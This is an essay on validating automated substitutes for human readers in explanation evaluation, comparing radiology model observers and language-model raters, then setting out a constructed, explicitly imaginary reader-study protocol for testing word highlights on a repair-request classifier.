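Reader studies are slow and expensive, so researchers in both fields look for programs that could replace human readers. Radiologists have long used model observers, programs that perform the reader's task on the same images and are scored the same way. The classic example, the Hotelling observer, computes a weighted sum of an image's pixels, using the weights that best separate images with a lesion from images without one. A channelized Hotelling observer first reduces the image to a few measurements, such as the strength of its coarse and fine patterns. Both depend on features that people choose and may not work on varied images, so many newer model observers are neural networks.

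### How researchers validate a model observer

Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the resolution of AI-based accelerated MR reconstruction*, built a model observer at the FDA to measure how much detail an MRI scan loses when the scanner saves time by collecting less data. The task was to distinguish a short line from two neighbouring dots in simulated brain images, which were produced either by a conventional method or by one that used AI to remove noise.

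A network trained on every kind of signal might learn to detect some too faint for people, which would make its results a poor guide to human performance. The researchers therefore trained it only on kinds of signal that a trained person had identified correctly in all 50 test pairs.

They then planned a reader study to check whether the program matched people to within 0.1 in the proportion of correct answers. A pilot with three readers showed that they needed four readers with 160 pairs of images each. In each pair, the reader picked the image with two dots. The share of correct picks in such a task is equivalent to the AUC. Each reader judged their pairs in four versions:

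| Data collected and method | People | Program | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20.6%, conventional | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.043 (−0.008 to 0.095) |
| 20.6%, AI | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.029 (−0.008 to 0.066) |
| 6.1%, conventional | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.065 (0.034 to 0.095) |
| 6.1%, AI | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.003 (−0.019 to 0.024) |

The program passed because all four intervals lie within the margin. But model observers are meant for comparing methods, and the program did this less well. With 6.1% of the data, the AI method improved people's score by 0.07 but the program's by only about 0.01. A margin of 0.1 on each score allows an error of up to 0.2 in the comparison, since the program's score could be too high for one method and too low for the other. The margin should instead apply to the difference between conditions.

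The largest loss the program measured was also outside the validated range. For signals 4 mm long, its AUC was about 40% lower on AI images made from 6.1% of the data than on conventional images made from all of it. The four readers saw no signals shorter than 5 mm and no images made from all the data.

Even so, the program was more informative than standard measures of image similarity. Those measures gave better scores to the AI method even for an image in which the method had turned a line into something like two dots.

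### Computed scores and human ratings

Most computed scores for explanations resemble those similarity measures more than a model observer, because they don't involve performing the reader's task. Schuff, Adel and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation*, studied systems that answer questions from Wikipedia articles and pick out supporting sentences as an explanation. A public leaderboard ranked these systems by how closely their answers and sentences matched the ones people had chosen. The researchers collected human ratings for ten systems from the leaderboard and five artificial ones, including one that gave correct answers with random sentences. The leaderboard's scores correlated poorly with the ratings and became less informative the more they were used, as Goodhart's law predicts for any measure that becomes a target.

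More recent scores have similar problems. A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. For example, it might say that a model would have called a mushroom edible if the mushroom had smelled different. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) had 167 people rate 85 such explanations about mushrooms, obesity or heart disease. They compared the ratings with seven common scores, such as the number of features changed. Six scores had almost no correlation with the overall rating (below 0.1), and the seventh had a correlation of 0.31.

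Some correlations also changed direction between topics. Scores for the diversity of the changed features correlated negatively with ratings for mushrooms and positively for obesity. Liedeker and colleagues conclude that people wanted simpler explanations for mushrooms. But their rating scale ran from 1 (definitely yes) to 4 (definitely no), and they don't mention reversing it, so the opposite may be true.

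The researchers also tried all 127 combinations of the scores, but their statistical models usually predicted human ratings less accurately than guessing the average rating every time. With at most 30 explanations per subject, the study could reliably detect only strong correlations, but a score that correlates only weakly with human ratings would be a poor substitute for people anyway.

### Language models that predict preferences

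A language model can read an explanation and rate it as a person would. Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues (2026), in *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation*, compared 14 models with 216 people. Another language model had written explanations for film recommendations, using different information for each style. Both groups rated the explanations from 1 to 5 on six qualities, such as satisfaction and persuasiveness. These are the average ratings for the five styles that people saw:

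| What the writing model knew or was told | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Write for a lay user and aim for transparency | 3.63 | 3.55 |
| The same, plus the user's viewing history | 3.57 | 3.54 |
| Write for a lay user, plus the viewing history | 3.50 | 3.47 |
| The viewing history only | 3.49 | 3.58 |
| The system's actual reason only | 3.12 | 2.61 |

The language models correctly predicted which style people would like least. They ranked the other four differently than people did, but people's ratings of those four were so close that the order hardly matters.

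However, the least popular style was the only one based on the system's actual reason for the recommendation. For the most popular style, the writing model had no information about the user's tastes and had to make them up. Both people and language models also preferred longer explanations. A language model can therefore predict people's preferences partly because it has some of the same biases, which helps in predicting which explanations will be popular but not in finding out which are true.

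*XAI-Arena* (Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.69 between ratings by GPT-5.4 and by 48 people. This figure combines eight qualities, and it is high partly because the model and the people both rated some qualities, such as clarity, higher than others. Someone choosing between explanations needs to know whether the model ranks them as people do on a single quality. When calculated separately for each quality, the correlation ranged from −0.89 for helping people act to 1 for simplicity. Each of these correlations was based on only four explanations, so a random ranking would have a 1 in 24 chance of matching people's ranking exactly.

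A language model's agreement with people on one task may not carry over to another. In *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (2026), language models agreed well with 12 people about whether explanations of software failures identified the cause, but poorly about whether they were brief enough; the models passed about 90% of the explanations for brevity. In *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone* (2026), conciseness was among the qualities on which a language model and people agreed most when rating explanations of image classifications, with a correlation of 0.92. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026), models had at best fair agreement with a legal expert about explanations of court decisions, but the sample of 30 documents was too small for a reliable estimate.

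### Language models that predict performance

People's preferences are a poor guide to their performance, so a model that accurately predicts which explanations people prefer may not predict how well people perform with them. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested both in *Can LLM Assist in the Evaluation of the Quality of Machine Learning Explanations?* They asked 38 people to identify which of two species of iris a flower belonged to, using LIME, similar examples or no explanation. They also ran GPT-4o and a small Mistral model 38 times each on the same task.

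People were significantly more accurate with either kind of explanation than with none. GPT-4o rated the explanations as much more useful than no explanation, but its accuracy did not differ significantly between the three conditions. A researcher who used GPT-4o's accuracy in place of people's would have wrongly concluded that the explanations didn't help.

The 38 runs were also a poor substitute for 38 people, because running one model many times measures its consistency rather than how much readers differ. GPT-4o's ratings varied so little between runs that the test statistics for differences between explanations were above 5,000, compared with about 20 to 30 for people.

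The broadest test so far is by Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, who had 14 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.8 Opus, take part in adapted versions of five published experiments. Three of these measured performance:

| What people did with the explanations | Average rank correlation between models and people |
|---|---|
| Improved a model by changing its training data | 0.57 |
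| Learned to predict blood alcohol levels | 0.71 |
| Classified people's incomes with an AI's advice | 0.67 |

The other two experiments measured what people said they would do. The average over all five was 0.65.

Kenny and colleagues explain why a model may rank explanations correctly even if its scores are wrong. Suppose people are right 70% of the time with explanation A and 66% with explanation B, while a model is right 90% with A and 88% with B. The model's score is 20 points too high for A and 22 for B. These errors differ by 2 points, less than the 4-point gap between people's scores, so the model still ranks A above B. If the model scored 95% with B, the errors would differ by 9 points and the model would wrongly rank B above A.

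The correlations are encouraging but less impressive than they look. Each performance experiment compared only three conditions, and half of all possible rankings of three conditions have a correlation of at least 0.5 with the right one. Of the 42 results for performance, 39 were positive, but the 14 models saw the same materials and probably share many tendencies. If they all behaved alike, the results would be closer to three independent successes than 39, and chance alone would produce three successes out of three one time in eight. The analysis also treats the human rankings as certain, although people in the blood alcohol experiment scored 63.6%, 61.4% and 59.0%, which is close enough for chance to affect the order.

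The researchers left a second advice experiment out of the average because the models were already very accurate without help. This problem will probably become more common as models improve, since researchers can't use a model that is already accurate without an explanation to measure how much the explanation would help a person. Newer models were not consistently better substitutes in this test. GPT-5 mini had an average correlation of 0.88, compared with 0.71 for GPT-5.5 and 0.61 for Claude 4.8 Opus. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026), which simulated participants in 12 behavioural studies, also found that larger models did not reliably match people better. Researchers may need to limit what a language model can use, as the FDA team did with its model observer.

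### A test for substitutes

Before replacing human readers with a program, researchers should compare the two in a reader study. They should first decide whether the program is meant to predict readers' preferences or their performance, and test it on that. The main result should be the program's estimate of the difference between two conditions minus the estimate from human readers.

Suppose people are 8 percentage points more accurate with explanation A than with explanation B, and the program is 6 points more accurate with A. The program underestimates the advantage by 2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 points too low to 1 point too high. If the margin, meaning the largest acceptable error, is 3 points, the program fails because its error could be as large as 5. The margin should be smaller than the smallest difference worth detecting. With a 10-point margin, a program could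 pass even if it reversed a 5-point advantage.

The test needs new cases and new explanation methods, because researchers may have adjusted the program or its instructions to suit the old ones. They could develop the program using four methods and test it on six others. A random ranking of six methods has only a 1 in 720 chance of being entirely right. Some of the new methods should be placebos or deliberately unfaithful, to check whether the program is misled when people are. Researchers should also repeat the test whenever the underlying language model changes.

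How much people agree with each other indicates how much agreement to expect between a model and people. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), which concerns chatbot behaviour rather than explanations, people and a language model judged whether replies broke particular rules. The model agreed with people almost as well as they agreed with each other, with an average kappa of 0.71 between the model and a person and 0.76 between two people. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) found that language models agreed least with people when judging plans for checking an explanation, where people also agreed less with each other.

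This yardstick has two limits. When people barely agree with each other, as with the film recommendations, a program can match their level of agreement without being useful. And if a program agrees with people as well as another person would, it can replace a single reader but not necessarily a group, because a group's average rating is more reliable than any one member's.

### The case for automated raters

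Automated raters can judge far more explanations than people can. The 14 models in the film study produced 8.9 million ratings, while each person rated eight explanations. A team with 18 styles of explanation could use a program to choose six and test only those with people. Picking six at random would keep the best style one time in three. A program that kept it nine times in ten would be useful even if its scores were inaccurate, because it would cut the human reading by two-thirds. Wardatzky et al. and Kenny et al. recommend using language models to shortlist explanations in this way.

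The argument for replacing human readers is stronger when an AI system is the intended user of the explanations. For example, an AI agent may use explanations to look for hidden faults in another model, as in the *AuditBench* experiments. The agent is then the reader, and an explanation that helps it find more faults is useful even if no person could understand it. *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants* (2026) points out that researchers must show that an AI resembles people if they make claims about people, but not if they study how AI systems behave.

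Such a study still needs the other parts of a reader study, and it should score the agent's performance rather than its opinion. To generalise to other agents, researchers need several different models as readers rather than many runs of one. If a person must check the agent's findings before acting on them, researchers should also use human readers to test whether people can tell when the agent is wrong.

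## A complete protocol for an explanation reader study

The following study is a constructed example. Nobody has run it, and its variances and results are imaginary.

A housing association uses a text classifier to sort tenants' repair requests into urgent and routine. Before the association releases a new version, its reviewers read some requests with the model's answers and look for signs that the model relies on something irrelevant, such as how the tenant signs off. The association is considering software that highlights the five words that contributed most to each answer. The study tests whether these highlights help reviewers find such faults.

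### Hypothesis and primary endpoint

For each request, the reader says whether the model relied on something it should have ignored. A reader who says yes also marks every phrase responsible. The reader then rates their confidence from 0 to 100. The FDA gives this order as an example and has the rating agree with the yes-or-no answer, so that one reading provides sensitivity, specificity and the AUC.

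The primary endpoint is the share of correct decisions. A "yes" is correct only if the reader marked at least one shortcut, meaning an irrelevant phrase that the model actually used. The model uses a shortcut in half of the cases, so sensitivity and specificity count equally.

The hypothesis is that readers make more correct decisions with highlights than with the model's answer alone. The association has decided that a gain of less than 10 percentage points would not justify the extra reading. If the difference between highlights and the answer alone is significant at the 0.05 level, the team tests highlights against a placebo, also at the 0.05 level. Because the team runs the second test only if the first succeeds, the overall risk of a false positive stays at 5%.

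### Models and requests

The team trains 18 classifiers. Six are sound, and each of the other 12 has two planted shortcuts, an obvious one such as a mention of a pet and a subtle one such as "Kind regards". Every faulty model has a different pair. In half of the faulty models the phrases push the answer towards "urgent", and in the other half towards "routine", so the answer doesn't reveal the fault. The team plants the shortcuts in three ways and trains the sound models by the same methods on clean data.

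Adebayo and colleagues (2020) divided faults into those that come from the training data, from the model's parameters and from unfamiliar inputs. The planted shortcuts all come from the training data, so the reader study can't show whether highlights would help reviewers notice other faults, such as a software bug that had reset part of a model.

Each model judges eight requests, which makes 144 cases. The team draws the requests at random from last year's, within groups defined by whether the model's answer is right, and edits them to add the phrases. Of the eight requests a reader sees from each model, two contain only the obvious phrase, two contain only the subtle one, two contain both and two contain neither. The sound models' requests contain similar phrases, but the models ignore them. A shortcut is involved in 72 cases and not in the other 72. The model's answer is right in half of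 each group, so a wrong answer isn't proof of a shortcut.

The team also uses the 72 cases with shortcuts to make the matched triplets. It writes each case in three versions, one with the obvious phrase, one with the subtle phrase and one with both, and checks that the model gives the same answer to all three. In the versions with only one shortcut, a neutral phrase of the same length replaces the other. As in the insurance example, the subtle fault appears equally often with and without the obvious one.

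### Who sets the truth

Three repair specialists decide by majority vote which requests are urgent, without seeing the models' answers. To establish which phrases each model used, two engineers replace a phrase with neutral text, run the model again and compare the odds it gives to its original answer. Replacing a shortcut must at least halve the odds, while replacing a similar phrase must change a sound model's odds by less than 10%. Odds work better than probabilities because, when a request contains both shortcuts, the model's probability for its answer may be so close to 100% that removing one shortcut would barely change it.

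The engineers also replace every other phrase in turn to look for shortcuts that nobody planted. If they find one, they use a different request. None of these five people takes part as a reader.

### Readers and training

The team recruits 36 reviewers, chosen at random from the staff lists of nine housing associations. That is more than in a typical radiology study, which according to Hillis has 4 to 10 readers, 25 to 100 cases with the disease and 25 to 100 without it. This study needs more readers because each reader sees any given case under only one condition.

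Adebayo and colleagues asked participants how much they knew about machine learning and checked their answers with three questions. The team does the same, but uses the results to describe the readers rather than to exclude them.

Readers practise on four models that don't appear in the main study. Some of these models are sound, and some of the highlights are unhelpful. In *Four-dimensional Computed Tomography Imaging in Primary Hyperparathyroidism*, readers received a presentation and 19 confirmed practice cases, then more training before they saw a new kind of image. Similarly, each session in this protocol begins with practice in that session's condition.

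In the instructions, the team tells readers that some models are sound and that a model may use no shortcuts, one or several for a given request, but not which shortcuts it planted. Adebayo and colleagues argue that finding an unexpected false signal is harder than confirming a suspected one, so a list of suspected shortcuts would make the task unrealistically easy.

### Conditions and assignment

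In the output-only condition, readers see the request and the model's answer. In the explanation condition, they also see the real method's highlights. In the placebo condition, they instead see highlights that cover the same number of words and fall on irrelevant words as often overall, but don't depend on what the model used. Readers have two minutes per request in every condition.

| Readers | Session 1: models 1–6 | Session 2: models 7–12 | Session 3: models 13–18 |
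|---|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | Output only | Explanation | Placebo |
| 7–12 | Output only | Placebo | Explanation |
| 13–18 | Explanation | Output only | Placebo |
| 19–24 | Explanation | Placebo | Output only |
| 25–30 | Placebo | Output only | Explanation |
| 31–36 | Placebo | Explanation | Output only |

Each session covers four faulty models and two sound ones, with 48 requests in all, and takes just over an hour and a half. Readers see a model's eight requests together in random order, as they would in a real review. In each row, each version of a triplet goes to two of the six readers.

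No reader sees the same model under two conditions, which limits carryover. No request appears twice, so the sessions can be one week apart instead of four. To check for remaining carryover, the team also compares the conditions using only the data from session 1.

### The analysis model

The main analysis is a mixed-effects logistic regression with fixed effects for condition and session, and random intercepts for readers, models and requests. Random slopes allow the effect of condition to vary across all three. The team converts the results to percentage points.

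The analysis also includes a random intercept for each pair of reader and model. Once a reader notices that a model relies on pets, they will look for pets in its next request, so their eight answers about that model tend to be good or bad together.

The FDA asks for a plan to check the analysis's assumptions and an alternative analysis in case they fail. Before collecting data, the team simulates 1,000 studies in which highlights have no average effect, and checks that the analysis finds a significant result in about 5% of them. If the software can't fit the full statistical model to the real data, the team first removes the random slopes for requests and keeps those for models, which contribute the most uncertainty.

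### Calculating the size

The calculation extends the earlier variance formula to models and reader-model pairs. The team has no pilot data yet, so these variances are assumptions, with accuracy measured from 0 to 1:

| Source of variation | Assumed variance | Divided by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition × reader | 0.002 | 36 readers | 0.000056 |
| Condition × model | 0.004 | 18 models | 0.000222 |
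| Condition × case | 0.02 | 144 requests | 0.000139 |
| Reader-model pair | 0.01 | 216 pairs per condition | 0.000046 |
| Residual | 0.15 | 1,728 answers per condition | 0.000087 |
| Total | | | 0.000550 |

Doubling the total and taking the square root gives a standard error of 3.3 percentage points. The study then has about 85% power to detect a 10-point gain.

If the condition × case variance were 0.04 instead of 0.02, the standard error would rise to 3.7 points and power would fall to about 76%. Restoring the original precision by recruiting more readers would take about 137 readers. The team could instead keep the same 36 readers, prepare 16 requests per model, and show each reader eight of them. That would restore the precision with no extra reading, though the specialists and engineers would have twice as many cases to check.

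### Why one model is not enough

Requests judged by the same model are not independent cases. If highlights happen to expose one model's shortcut particularly well, they will help with many of its requests. The next table keeps the readers and the 144 requests but varies the number of models:

| Models | Requests per model | True standard error | Standard error if the analysis ignores models |
|---|---|---|---|
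| 1 | 144 | 9.3 points | 2.4 points |
| 6 | 24 | 4.7 points | 2.4 points |
| 18 | 8 | 3.3 points | 2.4 points |

With one model, an analysis that ignores how the effect varies between models would find a significant difference about 62% of the time, even if highlights had no effect on average. With unlimited readers and requests, the true standard error would still be 8.9 points. A study of one model can't show whether the method works in general, but it can show whether highlights help with that model, which may be all its owner needs to know.

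Researchers who compare ways of training AI face the same problem. *Memory or a Clock?* (Reveron-Fonseca, 2026) compared two kinds of game-playing agent, training 30 copies of each from different random seeds, which determine the random choices made during training. Its tests count each training run, rather than each game map, as one observation. About ten pairs of runs would be enough to detect a 10-point difference in success rate. Detecting the same difference from yes-or-no verdicts on whether each agent had learned the task would take about a hundred pairs, because 76% of the variation in verdicts was noise from the evaluation itself. For a similar reason, the highlight study scores every request instead of only recording whether a reader eventually identified a model's fault.

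*Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* (2024) also recommends training several systems with different seeds. It warns that using the same seed for two methods doesn't make the comparison fair, because the seed can affect each method differently. But training 18 models with the same shortcut would cover only the randomness of training. To support a claim about shortcuts in general, the models also need different shortcuts.

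### Stopping and exclusions

The study ends when 36 readers have finished all three sessions, or on a date fixed in advance. Until then, nobody looks at accuracy by condition. The team can exclude people who misunderstand the instructions during practice, and can replace anyone who leaves before the main task. Everyone who starts the main task stays in the analysis. In every condition, running out of time without answering counts as a wrong answer.

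The team removes a request only if the software displayed it incorrectly or its answer key turns out to be wrong. Someone who hasn't seen the readers' answers decides whether to remove it, and any removal applies to every condition.

Reveron-Fonseca kept 64 new game maps sealed until the analysis was final, to avoid adjusting it after seeing the results. The software recorded which analysis opened the maps and would not open them again for a different one. The housing team could seal its answer key the same way.

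### Mock results

The last column gives the explanation condition minus the output-only condition, in percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval.

| | Output only | Placebo | Explanation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All requests | 57% | 58% | 68% | 11 (4 to 18) |
| Model's answer right | 58% | 57% | 64% | 6 (−2 to 14) |
| Model's answer wrong | 56% | 59% | 72% | 16 (8 to 24) |
| Shortcut used (sensitivity) | 42% | 42% | 62% | 20 (11 to 29) |
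| No shortcut used (specificity) | 72% | 74% | 74% | 2 (−6 to 10) |

The highlights helped, and they beat the placebo by 10 points (3 to 17), so most of the gain probably came from information about the model. The gain may be smaller than the 10 points the association wanted, since its interval goes down to 4.

The benefit was 10 points larger (1 to 19) when the model's answer was wrong, a difference unlikely to be due to chance alone. When the model used a shortcut but gave the right answer, readers with highlights found the shortcut only 46% of the time. They may have excused a bad reason because they agreed with the answer.

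In ordinary use, most answers are right. If 10% of answers are wrong instead of half, and shortcuts remain as common, the expected gain falls to 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 16, or 7 points. Given these results, the association might reserve the highlights for requests where a reviewer already disagrees with the model, though it would need to test that policy separately.

After allowing for chance, the benefit has a standard deviation of 6 points across readers. If individual benefits follow a bell curve, the middle 95% range from −1 to 23 points, and highlights make about one reader in 30 less accurate. The benefit varies more across models, with a standard deviation of 9 points. Highlights would make readers less accurate with about one model in nine, so the association should also test them with its own classifier.

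In the triplets, readers with highlights marked 44% of subtle shortcuts that appeared alone and 32% of those beside an obvious one, a drop of 12 points (3 to 21). For readers with only the model's answer, the figures were 18% and 15%. The drop was 9 points greater with highlights, but the interval for that comparison runs from −4 to 22. Readers without highlights also found so few subtle shortcuts that their rate had little room to fall. The study therefore gives good evidence that readers using highlights miss more subtle shortcuts when an obvious one is present, but not that highlights make this problem worse.

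### A cheaper version

A small team could run the study with six colleagues as readers and six models, with 16 requests per model. Four of the models would be faulty. Each reader would see real highlights for three models and placebo highlights for the other three, and the team would swap these for half of the readers. The reading would take about 19 hours in total, instead of 173.

| What the team saves on | What it can no longer claim |
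|---|---|
| Six colleagues instead of 36 reviewers from nine employers | That other reviewers would benefit |
| Six models instead of 18 | That highlights work for other models or shortcuts |
| No output-only condition | That highlights are better than no highlights |
| No triplets | Anything about second faults |
| 576 readings instead of 5,184 | Much about gains smaller than about 14 points |

The third limit is easy to overlook. If placebo highlights distract people, real ones could beat them and still be no better than nothing.

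With the same assumed variances, the standard error for these six readers and six models would be about 5 points. That figure treats the readers and models as fixed, so it includes only the variation from new requests and from inconsistency in the readers' answers. Radiologists sometimes accept a similar restriction. *Diagnostic assessment of artificial intelligence reconstruction on accelerated prostate MRI* calculated its confidence intervals by resampling patients 10,000 times while keeping the same eight radiologists. *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies* describes results for a fixed group of readers as a useful first step on a question nobody has studied before.

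Studies of this size are common in explanation research. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025), six computer science graduate students marked the concepts that a model should not have relied on, each for four combinations of data set and model type. Six students are enough to try out a debugging method, but they are weak evidence about how well professional reviewers would do.

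The small team should not save money by dropping the sound models or by replacing the accuracy score with ratings.

### What to report

Medical journals already have checklists for this kind of research. The best known for diagnostic tests is STARD, the Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic Accuracy. *Developing a reporting guideline for artificial intelligence-centred diagnostic test accuracy studies* explains that its 2015 version did not cover problems specific to AI. The new version, STARD-AI, appeared in *Nature Medicine* in September 2025, according to EQUATOR Network's *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*. The review *Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists, Items, Guidelines* warns that STARD-AI's length may discourage people from using it and that it lacks detailed instructions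 for authors.

Other checklists cover later stages. According to *Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy*, DECIDE-AI covers the first small-scale use of an AI system in real care, including its safety and how people work with it. SPIRIT-AI covers clinical trial plans, and CONSORT-AI covers trial results. DECIDE-AI leaves out interpretability because its expert group knew of no generally accepted way to measure it. An explanation study therefore has to adapt these checklists and add its own items.

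Details that seem minor are often missing from published reader studies. Of the 51 reviewed in *Multi-Reader Multi-Case Studies Using the Area under the Receiver Operator Characteristic Curve*, 28 did not make clear whether readers knew how common the disease was, and 14 did not make clear whether the order of the tests varied. A report on the highlight study should include:

- the exact version of each classifier and of the highlighting software, with the settings used and pictures of what readers saw under each condition;
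- how the team trained each model, which shortcuts it planted, and how strongly each model relied on them;
- where the requests came from, how many the team rejected and why, and how common each kind is in ordinary use;
- who set the answer key, what they could see, and how often they disagreed;
- how many reviewers the team invited, how many refused or dropped out, and their experience and training;
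- what readers knew about the share of faulty models, and the full assignment table;
- the analysis plan, its date, and every later change;
- accuracy under each condition, with sensitivity and specificity, separate results for right and wrong answers, and confidence intervals that state whether they cover new readers, new requests and new models;
- the estimated variances;
- time spent per request, and how often readers changed or ignored the verdict that the highlights suggested;
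- who paid for the study, and whether anyone involved sells or developed the highlighting software.

The team should also publish the analysis code and, if the readers agree, their answers with names removed. If it holds back any requests or models for future studies, it should report how many.
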